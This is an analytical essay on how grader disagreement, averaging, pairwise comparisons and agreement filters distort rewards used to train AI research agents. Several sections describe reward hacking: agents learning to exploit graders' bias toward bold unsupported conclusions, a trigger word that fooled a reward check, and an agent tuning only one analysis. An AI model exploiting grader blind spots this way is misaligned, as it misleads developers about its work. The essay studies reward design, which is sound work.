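Another study led to a dispute about standards of evidence. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of their estimates, 25% were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and 58% were not significant, and the teams' conclusions closely followed significance. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, objected that the estimates hardly varied and nearly all were close to zero. On a standardised scale, 90% of them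 were between −0.037 and 0.037. A grader who only checks for significance would accept an effect in 42% of these cases, but one who also expects the effect to be large enough to matter would probably reject almost all of them.

Graders would probably disagree less than the analysts in many-analysts studies do. Each analyst does a separate calculation, so their conclusions often differ because their results do, whereas all the graders of one report see the same results. A grader can also accept an analysis they would not have chosen. In the red-card study, peer ratings did not account for the spread in results, so the raters apparently found analyses with quite different results about equally good. But a grader who has to decide whether an analysis was adequate faces many of the choices that divided the analysts, such as which variables to adjust for.

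LLM judges may not share assumptions either. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had language models analyse the same data, varying the model and the framing of the prompt. The models differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which regression method they used and how they calculated standard errors.

### Concepts that are hard to put into words

A rubric can make graders share an assumption only if words can convey it. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how well one language model can convey a concept to another. They used 1,270 concepts that people apply when judging writing, from fields such as humour, news, mathematics and peer review.

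In one test, a model labels texts yes or no according to a prompt that describes a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees 30 of the labelled texts without the prompt and writes the rule it thinks produced the labels. The first model then applies this rule to texts the second has not seen. The more closely these labels match the ones it gives under the original prompt, the better the first model has conveyed the concept.

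Spangher and colleagues repeated the test with 14 models of different sizes and fitted a curve to the results for each concept to predict whether stronger models would do better. As a benchmark, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They also searched for published studies of how well people agree on each concept or a similar one.

| | Models convey it now | Stronger models may convey it | Progress levels off below the benchmark |
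|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 321 | 884 | 65 |
| Typical kinds | Local patterns | Whole-text structure, verifiable features | Identity and social groups |
| Example | Setup and punchline | Coherence of a story's invented world | A comedian's distinct voice |
| Concepts with a study of human agreement | 185 | 494 | 37 |
| Of these, moderate or high agreement | 60% | 43% | 76% |

Local patterns, which a reader can find in a sentence or two, are easier to convey than the structure of a whole text. Judging interpretation often depends on that larger structure, because a grader has to compare the conclusion with methods and results that may be many pages earlier. One of the peer-review concepts, "claim-evidence alignment and causal caution", is nearly the same as interpretation. Spangher and colleagues class it as a verifiable feature, and it is in the middle group, so their models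 conveyed it imperfectly but stronger ones may do better. The best current models may already do so, since all 14 models in the study had at most 73 billion parameters and were much weaker.

A concept that models struggle to convey is not necessarily subjective. Studies measured agreement on 37 concepts in the last group, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of them, which is the 76% in the table. For example, trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on whom a dark-humour meme targets. A further 28 concepts in the group had no study, so the share for the whole group is unknown. The highest figures come mostly from trained people using a fixed set of definitions, and untrained people agree much less on the same concepts.

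The reverse is also common. Across the first two groups, people agreed poorly on 53% of the concepts that had been studied. In one study, Inglis and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians to judge an elementary proof. The mathematicians split over whether it was valid, and the study's title refers to their "different standards". The 53% is uncertain, because more than a third of the findings of poor agreement come from a single study of 48 short stories, and many studies measured agreement on a whole work instead of the concept. Still, these results give little support to the idea that people disagree about the same things that are hard for models to convey. Experts with clear definitions might agree on a conclusion even when LLM judges don't.

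The test rewards any rule that the second model can recover, even a wrong one, and this weakness matters for grading. If the first model labelled every long report as well argued, the second could learn that rule perfectly without either model assessing the argument.

### When only one grader finds the flaw

Spangher and colleagues also cite an older experiment that directly concerns interpretation. Baxt and colleagues (1998) gave 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript with planted errors, and 68% missed that its conclusions were unsupported. The researchers had put that flaw there on purpose, so the disagreement was not a matter of opinion.

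From the grades alone, a missed flaw would have looked like a disagreement about interpretation. If each reviewer independently finds such a flaw 32% of the time, two reviewers give the same verdict in 56% of cases. Over a batch of papers that all had such flaws, kappa would be 0. On a panel of three, exactly one reviewer would find the flaw 44% of the time, and none would find it 31% of the time.

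The cause of a disagreement therefore matters when a developer averages grades. Suppose the report on A and B deserves 0.2 because the agent tuned only A. If graders know this but their scores scatter randomly around 0.2, the mean gets closer to 0.2 as more graders are added. But if 32% of graders notice the tuning and give 0.2, and the rest give 0.8, adding graders brings the mean closer to about 0.61. With five graders, there is an 85% chance that at least one finds the flaw, but the expected mean is still 0.61. Averaging treats the low grade as noise, even though it contains the information the developer needs.

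A lone objection can also be wrong or unimportant. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged that about four in five of the AI criticisms no human reviewer had made were correct, but the results in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) are less encouraging. AI analysts looked for alternative analyses that could affect the findings of published papers. For 41 of the 55 affected findings, only one analyst identified the problem. Experts examined five cases from one of the agents. In two, the alternative analysis suggested a substantial change to the conclusions but was probably less defensible than the original. In the other three, it added only minor qualifications.

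Five cases are too few to estimate how often lone objections are wrong, but they show that a developer cannot adopt the lowest grade without someone checking the objection behind it. The developer therefore needs the grader's reasons as well as the score, because a grader who found the tuning in the script and a grader who misread the results could both give the report 0.2.

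## What averaging does to the reward

### The checkable share of the grade

In a simple model of how averaging changes what a reward depends on, each grade is the sum of two scores, one for the report's checkable parts and one for its interpretation. Across a large batch of reports, each of a grader's two scores has a variance of 1. All graders share a fraction ρ of that variance, and the remaining 1 − ρ is specific to each grader. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, split reviewers' overall scores in much the same way, but here each part of the grade has its own ρ.

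As with the NeurIPS committees' mean scores, averaging over *n* graders leaves the shared part of each score as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by *n*:

variance = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

Suppose ρ is 0.8 for the checkable score and 0.2 for the interpretive one. With one grader, both variances are 1, so each part accounts for half the variation in the grades. With five graders, the variances are 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 and 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, so the checkable part accounts for 0.84/1.20, or 70%. The checkable part's share approaches 80% as the number of graders grows.

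These values of ρ are invented. The alphas from the COVID-19 appraisal, 0.59 for the graph and 0.15 for concurrent changes, can serve as rough stand-ins for real ones. They give a checkable share of 68% with five graders, and the share again approaches 80% as graders are added. The model also assumes that the two scores are uncorrelated. If graders who like a report score it higher on everything, the two parts overlap and the shares are less meaningful.

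Variance matters because training can favour the components whose scores vary most. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, if the reward in GRPO is a sum of uncorrelated components and the group of outputs is large, a component's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the model above, this correlation is 0.71 for both parts with one grader. With five graders, it is 0.84 for the checkable part and 0.55 for interpretation.

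Ichihara and colleagues also showed that performance on a component with little variance can get worse during training. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and noted that the readability scores varied more. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved from 0.67 to 0.90 on readability but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 on accuracy. In one case it returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation and scored 0.99 for readability. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time. When Ichihara and colleagues rescaled the two rewards to have equal variance, the figure rose to 68.8%.

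In that experiment, readability scores varied because some translations really were easier to read. Random grading mistakes, by contrast, don't favour any particular kind of report. The agent therefore learns nothing from a score that is pure noise, even when that score correlates strongly with the advantage.

### If the disagreement is error

The drop in the interpretive share from 50% to 30% and then towards 20% may not be a loss. If the individual part of each score is pure error, the agent can learn only from the shared part. The table separates the shared and individual parts of the averaged grade's variance, using the same values of ρ.

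| Number of graders | Shared, checkable | Shared, interpretive | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Very many | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

The shared interpretive signal grows from 10% of the total to 17% and then towards 20%. The interpretive share as a whole falls only because most of it was noise, which averaging removes. The shared checkable signal is four times as large as the interpretive one in every row. So if the disagreement is error, averaging doesn't cause the imbalance, and going back to a single grader would keep the imbalance and add noise.

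On average, the mean of five grades also pushes the agent in the same direction as one randomly picked grader's grade, but less erratically. GRPO complicates this slightly by dividing by the group's standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that this division changes the size of the whole group's update but not the relative weights of the components.

Averaging helps interpretation most when the reports differ in nothing else. Suppose every report in a group has a working script and accurate citations, so only the interpretive scores differ. With one grader, 20% of the remaining variance is shared. With five, it is 0.20/0.36, or 56%. This large gain matters because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which gives every group the same spread even if its rewards differ only by noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*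 (2025) makes this point by writing the reward as true utility plus noise. In its experiments with a reward model trained on comparisons, leaving out this division improved both the quality and the diversity of the outputs.

The argument that averaging neglects interpretation therefore also requires that graders' individual differences carry information. Cortes and Lawrence allow for this by suggesting that the differences may come from expertise or perspective.

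### If one grader finds what the others miss

Suppose five graders score a report out of 10, and each deducts four points for every serious fault they notice. The report has two serious faults. One of its tests failed, which all five graders notice because the failure is in the log. Its conclusion is also unsupported, which only one grader notices.

| | Failed test | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
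| Points deducted by the five graders | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean loss | 4 | 0.8 |
| Median loss | 4 | 0 |

Every grader who notices either fault deducts four points for it, but the failed test lowers the mean score five times as much as the unsupported conclusion does. The unsupported conclusion does not lower the median score at all.

An agent with limited effort, such as a fixed number of searches or a limit on length, will learn to correct the test rather than the conclusion, because correcting the test gains 4 points and correcting the conclusion gains 0.8. Even if the test takes four times as much work, correcting it still gains more per unit of effort (1 point against 0.8). If the reward is the median, the agent has no reason to work on the conclusion.

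GRPO can even reinforce an unsupported conclusion for a while. Suppose four reports cover every combination of the two faults, and one grader in five notices each unsupported conclusion. The mean grades are 10 for the report with no faults, 9.2 for the one with only an unsupported conclusion, 6 for the one with only a failed test, and 5.2 for the one with both. Their advantages are about 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. Training makes the report with only an unsupported conclusion more likely because its advantage is positive, and makes the one with only a failed test less likely.

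This may change once the agent passes its tests every time. A group might then have grades of 10, 10, 9.2 and 9.2, with advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The conclusion alone would determine these advantages, even though it is still worth only 0.8 points, so an agent that masters the checkable parts could later catch up on interpretation. But research code is rarely easy enough to get right every time, and a developer may stop training before the agent gets that far.

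The example is also simpler than real grading, where the number of graders who notice a flaw varies. If each of the five graders has a 20% chance of noticing it, all five will miss it in 33% of reports, and those reports will lose no reward. The median score drops only when at least three graders notice the flaw, which happens 6% of the time.

A single grader picked at random would also deduct 0.8 points on average, so the mean is no worse than one grader. But the developer collected five readings, and averaging them gives the one useful finding only a fifth of its weight.

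Research on other labelling tasks gives mixed evidence on how informative annotator disagreement is. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies a task fairly close to grading interpretation, which is detecting arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated (enthymemes). Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these "none". A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit cases in the test set, while one trained on the full spread of labels found 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so keeping the disagreement may not explain the whole gain.

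*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, found less encouraging results. A model trained on the full spread of labels did not do significantly better on any group of disputed posts. A third model, with a separate output for each annotator, did worst on the disputed posts. Averaging those outputs for its final prediction may have removed the minority views it had learned.

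Disagreement usually contains both errors and real differences. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping differences between groups. On synthetic data with known answers, the model recovered the truth better than traditional methods of combining labels. A plain mean can't separate errors from real differences because it gives a careless grade and a specialist's objection the same weight.

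### Reward models trained on comparisons

Reward models trained on comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a grader prefers report A to report B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Turning this around gives the reward gap that matches an observed preference:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

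Suppose two reports differ only in whether a citation is accurate, and 85% of graders choose the better one. The reward gap is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If two reports differ only in whether the conclusion follows, and 60% choose the better one, the gap is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If the two faults are equally serious, the gaps should be equal, but the citation gap is about four times as large. A report with an accurate citation and an unsound conclusion will therefore score about 1.3 higher than one with an inaccurate citation and a sound conclusion.

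The 85% and 60% are shares of graders who choose the better report. Percent agreement between two independent graders would be lower, at 74.5% and 52%. Lv and colleagues' experts had 71.4% agreement, which corresponds to about 83% choosing the better report if all pairs were equally hard. The reward gap would then be about 1.6, whereas putting 71.4% straight into the formula would wrongly give 0.9.

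Random error does more harm to comparisons than to averaged scores. Averaging cancels the errors and preserves the size of the difference between two reports, while a comparison records only which report won. If 40% of graders misread an argument that all of them would judge the same way after a careful reading, the reward model is trained on a 60–40 split and learns a small gap. The Bradley–Terry model treats the split as a measure of how much better one report is, but it may only reflect how hard the difference is to see.

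In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed what happens when annotators differ in ways that the reward model can't observe. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is, what they know, and which criterion they had in mind.

Their main theorem is that Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another output. A model trained by least-squares regression on scores would learn each output's mean score. The two rankings agree if the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every output, but can disagree if some annotators care much more than others.

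Suppose one report draws a bold conclusion that its results don't support, and another draws a careful conclusion. Four graders in five miss the problem and score the bold report 6 and the careful one 5. The fifth sees it and scores the bold report 1 and the careful one 9.

| | Bold report | Careful report |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 80% of graders | 6 | 5 |
| Score from 20% of graders | 1 | 9 |
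| Mean score | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Share of comparisons won | 80% | 20% |

Averaging the scores gives the careful report the higher reward. A reward model trained on comparisons instead scores the bold report higher by ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, because comparisons don't record how strongly the fifth grader objected. So averaging scores can preserve a minority's objection better than comparisons do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the mean utilities from comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could itself be dangerous, and here the fifth grader could be wrong.

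Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed criteria on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful chatbot response and others the less harmful one. They had reward models score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so in 52.4%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. A reward model for research could blend its criteria in the same way if some graders compare citations while others compare arguments.

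Later papers examined how much utility the Borda ranking can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on how far the Borda winner's average utility can fall short of the best available. The bound depends on β, which describes how closely annotators' choices follow their own utilities. By its formula, the best output has at most 1.17 times the average utility of the Borda winner when β is 1, and at most 6.4 times when β is 5. The guarantee gets weaker as annotators become more consistent because someone who always picks their favourite, however slight the preference, reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

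*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three strategies and three questions. It would arise, for example, if strategy A had utilities of 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, strategy B had 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C had 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. C has the highest total, 2.6, but never comes first on any question. Borda count selects A, whose total is 2. A research agent could face the same choice if A meant always drawing a confident conclusion and C meant drawing a qualified one. Graders might slightly prefer the confident conclusion on two questions, but on the third it would make the report worthless.

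The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the general tendency as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. It suggests this may be one reason models trained on preferences tend to give safe, average answers.

Real reward models don't follow the Bradley–Terry arithmetic very closely, though. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had compared or scored each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and on all the individual labels, then measured how confident the models were on new pairs.

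| Training data | Average confidence when annotators agreed | Average confidence when annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.718 | 0.678 |

Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to the response it scores higher, so it is 0.5 when the two scores are equal. The models were nearly as confident on the disputed pairs as on the others, and on MultiPref with majority labels they were slightly more confident on the disputed pairs. Majority labels partly explain this, because a 3–1 vote becomes the same label as a 4–0 vote, but training on every label gives a similar pattern. A likely reason is that a reward model learns which general features preferred responses tend to have and applies them to new pairs, rather than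 learning a separate gap for each pair.

This weakens the prediction that interpretation will get exactly a quarter of the reward of an accurate citation, but it doesn't show that interpretation is safe. The measure concerns whichever response the model favours, whether or not the annotators favoured it too. In a sample that Zhang and colleagues classified by hand, differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. A reward model could therefore be very confident about two conflicting arguments because one is longer. Disputes over the style of a chatbot's answers may also differ from disputes over whether a conclusion follows. (Dropping the split comparisons avoids the forced choice, but creates the problems of an agreement filter.)

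### Slower learning or the wrong lesson

If graders are merely unreliable about conclusions, training may still teach the agent to draw sound ones, only more slowly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. Their result depends on a single number:

*J* = share of good outputs that pass − share of bad outputs that pass

If *J* is positive, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero. If *J* is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, the bad outputs take over. With *p* for the share of bad outputs, σ for the standard deviation of the reward and η for the learning rate, the rate of change is:

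rate of change of *p* = −η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²

Errors that leave *J* above zero slow learning but don't change the final result. Rad and colleagues used artificially corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. As predicted, its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

Suppose graders pass 68% of unsound conclusions, as Baxt and colleagues' reviewers did, and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones. Then *J* is 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27, which is poor but positive. If graders make 5% errors in both directions on a checkable component, *J* is 0.90. When half of the outputs are bad, the equation predicts that the agent improves about 2.6 times as fast on the checkable component but eventually masters both.

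How the developer combines the grades affects *J*. Taking the mean of five pass-or-fail grades keeps the expected gap at 0.27 and makes it vary less. Under a majority vote, an unsound conclusion fails only if at least three of the five graders notice the problem. That happens 19% of the time, so 81% of unsound conclusions pass, as do nearly all sound ones, and *J* drops to 0.19. On the checkable component, the same vote raises *J* from 0.90 to almost 1. Adding graders moves the majority vote's *J* toward 1 for flaws that most graders notice and toward 0 for flaws that most of them miss, so the case against majority voting is stronger than the case against the mean.

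*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, finds that random errors mostly slow learning, but that they also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Both conditions are common. A grader that misses a flaw in a conclusion wrongly passes a bad output, which the review reports does more harm, for the same *J*, than wrongly failing a good one.

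Training with rewards from an LLM judge instead of accurate rewards can lower a model's score slightly or substantially. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained with accurate rewards reached a peak score of 0.900. With a 30-billion-parameter judge it reached 0.871, and with a 4-billion-parameter judge only 0.704. Each judge's result comes from a single training run, and the judges differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

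Bias is more dangerous than random error because an agent can learn to exploit it. Suppose graders pass 90% of bold conclusions that the results don't support, but only 80% of careful conclusions that the results do support. *J* is then 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, and training moves the agent towards the bold conclusions. Adding graders with the same bias makes the reward more consistent without changing its direction.

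*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested reward errors that a model can trigger. In one setting, the reward wrongly passed answers that contained the word "python". When this trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training slowed down a lot but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the error and learned almost normally. By analogy, a habit that fools every grader is a greater threat than one that fools half of them, even though the graders would agree more when all of them are fooled.

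### Experiments on research agents

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a research agent on averaged grades and then measures its interpretation separately. The effects described so far are inferred from arithmetic and from experiments with code, translation and chatbots.

Researchers use averaged grades as rewards. In *CycleResearcher* (2024), a reward model simulates several reviewers of a paper and averages their overall scores, which reflect presentation and contribution as well as soundness. The model also gives a score for soundness, but a reward based on that score alone would still combine interpretation with checkable faults.

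*PaperCritic* (2026) trains AI reviewers to assess the soundness of papers. It uses one reward model for soundness and another for substantiveness, and compares this with training on a single overall preference. The same comparison for an agent that writes research, rather than reviews it, would come close to the missing experiment.

The nearest result for research agents is from Lv and colleagues. Their model had learned to write rubrics from the experts' majority choices, and they used these rubrics to train agents that write reports. They tested the agents on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, where LLM judges score each report separately on four qualities. The table shows how many points each agent gained from the training. ReAct and MaMs are two ways of organising an agent's searching and writing.

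| Agent | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Following instructions | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with ReAct | 4.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch with ReAct | 3.9 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch with MaMs | 9.4 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

Depth, the quality closest to interpretation, improved most in all three cases. For the last agent, it rose from 38.5 to 48.1, while training on general rubrics written by people raised it only to 39.8. This is some evidence that training on a reward built from majority choices can improve the harder parts of research.

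But a deep analysis can still reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support, and the LLM judges may have mistaken longer or more elaborate reasoning for better reasoning. Depth was also each agent's lowest score before training, so it had the most room to improve. None of the four scores measures the accuracy of figures or citations, so they can't show whether the checkable parts improved even more. Lv and colleagues used only majority labels, so it is unknown how the agents would have done with averaged scores, or with a reward that gave more weight to a lone expert's objection.

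## What filtering for agreement removes

A mean uses every grade, however much the graders differ. Many developers instead discard whatever graders disagree on, usually because they regard disagreement as noise. Developers can discard outputs, rubric items or graders, or keep everything and give less weight to what seems unreliable.

| Filter | What goes in | What it removes | How the reward changes |
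|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping outputs or comparisons | Several grades for each output or pair | Outputs or pairs with split grades | Training learns nothing from them |
| Dropping rubric items | Several verdicts on each item, across many outputs | Items on which graders often differ | The other items share all the weight |
| Dropping graders | Each grader's record against other graders or an answer key | Graders who often deviate | The remaining graders decide every grade |
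| Weighting by reliability | An estimate of how reliable each grader or item is | Nothing entirely | Unreliable grades or items count for less |

### Dropping outputs and comparisons

Suppose three graders independently compare pairs of reports. In half of the pairs, the reports differ in something checkable, and each grader picks the better report with probability 0.85. In the other half, they differ in whether the conclusion follows, and that probability is 0.60. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all three graders agree.

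The three graders are unanimous, rightly or wrongly, on 62% of the checkable pairs (0.85³ + 0.15³) and 28% of the interpretive ones (0.60³ + 0.40³). If only unanimous pairs are kept, an even mix therefore becomes 31% interpretive. With five graders, it would be 17%.

The case for filtering is that the surviving labels are more accurate:

| | Checkable pairs | Interpretive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all pairs kept: correct labels | 94% | 65% |
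| Unanimous pairs only: share kept | 62% | 28% |
| Unanimous pairs only: correct labels | 99% | 77% |

But requiring unanimity also leaves far fewer interpretive labels. For every 100 interpretive pairs, majority voting gives 65 correct labels and 35 wrong ones, a surplus of 30. Unanimity gives about 22 correct and 6 wrong, a surplus of about 15. The surplus on checkable pairs falls less steeply, from 88 to 61. So if the training signal depends on the surplus of correct labels, the filter increases the advantage of the checkable pairs from about 3 to 1 to about 4 to 1, even though it makes both kinds of label more accurate.

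This assumes that most graders are right. Suppose instead that only 32% of graders notice an unsupported conclusion, as in Baxt and colleagues' experiment, and that the rest prefer the report containing it. All three graders then agree on 35% of such pairs, and 91% of the labels kept are wrong, compared with 76% under majority voting. Filtering therefore improves labels when graders' mistakes are scattered, but makes them worse when most graders miss the same flaw.

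*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built to train reward models for chatbots. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response, and the developers kept the three ratings closest to one another. They then dropped the samples, about 10% of the total, whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Together with other quality checks, this filtering excluded about half of all annotations.

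Suppose three annotators rate a response 4, 4 and 1, and two more rate it 4 and 3. The three closest ratings are all 4, so the 1 is dropped, even if that annotator was the only one to notice a false claim. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.791 in the final data, but some of that rise was inevitable because the developers had kept the ratings that agreed most closely.

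Wang and colleagues don't break down the discarded ratings by cause. The prompts were mostly everyday requests to a chatbot, and ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, so many of the disputes may have been about whether an answer was right. The developers tolerated differences of up to 2 points partly because they accepted that some disagreement reflects personal preference. A reward model trained on the data scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, the best result at the time. This suggests the dataset is good, but doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

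Other experiments compare filtered and unfiltered data, with a reward model as the second grader. They drop a pair if the reward model's ranking contradicts the original label. In *WorldPM* (2025), this filter raised the RewardBench score of a model trained on Quora data from 69.0 to 85.4, but with StackExchange data the score rose only from 84.4 to 84.9. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports gains on almost all benchmarks for two chatbots trained directly on comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reverses the disputed labels instead of dropping the pairs. When an earlier reward model was used as the filter, people agreed with only 57% of the reversed labels, though they agreed more often with those from the full method.

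These results show that filtering can help a lot when the original labels are poor, but they don't show what kinds of disagreement the filters removed. If a reward model missed unsupported conclusions, its scores would conflict with the labels of people who noticed them, and the filter would drop or reverse those labels. Very strict filtering can also hurt performance. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), performance fell sharply when the developers discarded the 90% of pairs with the closest scores, which suggests that some hard pairs are worth keeping.

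Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of filtering during reinforcement learning. Two LLM judges rate each answer from 1 to 5. If their ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the method replaces the answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group, so the answer's advantage is zero.

For example, suppose both judges give two reports a 5 and a third report, with a failed test, a 3. A fourth report has an unsupported conclusion, and one judge gives it a 5 while the other gives it a 2. With plain averaging, the fourth report gets a reward of 3.5 and an advantage of about −0.7, so training makes it less likely. With the filter, its advantage is 0. This removes the only penalty for the unsupported conclusion, while the penalty for the failed test grows from about −1.3 to −1.6.

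In the experiments, however, filtering improved the results. On HealthBench, it raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347 with one pair of judges and from 0.330 to 0.364 with another. Using the best single judge gave 0.339, so both pairs beat it only with the filter. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, filtering raised accuracy from 0.372 to 0.412, but over five training runs this was not significantly better than using the best single judge.

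The gain depended heavily on the threshold. Liu and colleagues tried several on 1,000 HealthBench questions:

| Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 14% left the model slightly worse than before training (0.266). Dropping 2% hurt and dropping 5% helped, which is odd, so differences between training runs may be as large as the effect of the filter. The published intervals for HealthBench cover variation between test questions, not between runs. Liu and colleagues also chose the best threshold on questions from the same test, which probably makes the HealthBench gain look somewhat larger than it is.

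They do not report what the judges disagreed about in the dropped answers, but they warn that the filter could exclude cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. Neither test measures whether a model draws sound conclusions from research results, so a loss of that ability could have gone unnoticed.

Filtering can affect the evaluation of judges as well as training. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) drops the research questions on which human experts' ratings had a negative intraclass correlation, then compares its LLM judges with the experts on the remaining 37. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well the judges do on questions that divide experts.

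### Dropping rubric items

Dropping rubric items with low grader agreement can remove interpretation from the score completely. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted items, six checkable with a kappa of 0.8 and four interpretive with a kappa of 0.25. If the developer drops every item with a kappa below 0.4, the weight of interpretation falls from 40% to zero.

Filtering for agreement can reverse the ranking of two reports. Suppose one report passes all six checkable items and no interpretive ones, and another passes five checkable items and all four interpretive ones. With the full rubric, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.9. After filtering removes the interpretive items, they are 1.0 and 0.83, so training favours the report whose conclusions don't follow.

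In practice, kappa would vary among items of the same kind. If the four interpretive items had kappas of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.45, only the last would pass the filter, and it would carry a seventh of the weight. The filter could also remove checkable items that agents almost always satisfy, because kappa is lower when nearly all the grades are the same, but the agent would learn little from those items.

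Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, applied a very strict filter of this kind to a test of financial research agents. They collected 104 questions from users of a financial research service, had ten research products answer each one, and used language models to write 14,450 yes-or-no rubric items. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then applied every item to the ten reports on its question. The team kept an item only if all three judges agreed on all ten reports, which left 3,687 items, or 26%. They then dropped 1,087 items that didn't separate the reports, nearly all because every report passed, which left 2,600.

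Requiring agreement on ten reports magnifies small differences in how often judges agree on each item. In a test of research agents, the two judges in *Autorubric* (2026), a tool for grading with rubrics, disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about items that ask for critical analysis, but on only 14–15% for items that ask for enumeration or depth. If all items of a kind were equally difficult and the judges had to agree on all ten reports, about 4% of the critical-analysis items would pass (0.721¹⁰), compared with about 21% of the others. Items vary in difficulty, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

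Luan and colleagues don't say how many of the removed items were interpretive. Their rubric items cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. In a separate test, one judge graded the same reports three times, and its verdict stayed the same in 93.2% of cases for instruction following and 90.0% for insight. This suggests that the filter removed more insight items, but a 3-point difference in one judge's consistency is weak evidence about how often three judges disagree. Insight may include value judgements as well as whether a conclusion follows.

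The filter also removed items on which people agree. Luan and colleagues compared the judges with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts. The judges were split on 616 of these, but the analysts were unanimous on 245 of those 616. Luan and colleagues accept such losses because they prefer a small, reliable set of items to a larger, noisier one. When both panels were unanimous, they gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time, so the remaining items probably measure what they cover well. Luan and colleagues used the items only for evaluation, and they don't report how the products would have ranked on all 14,450.

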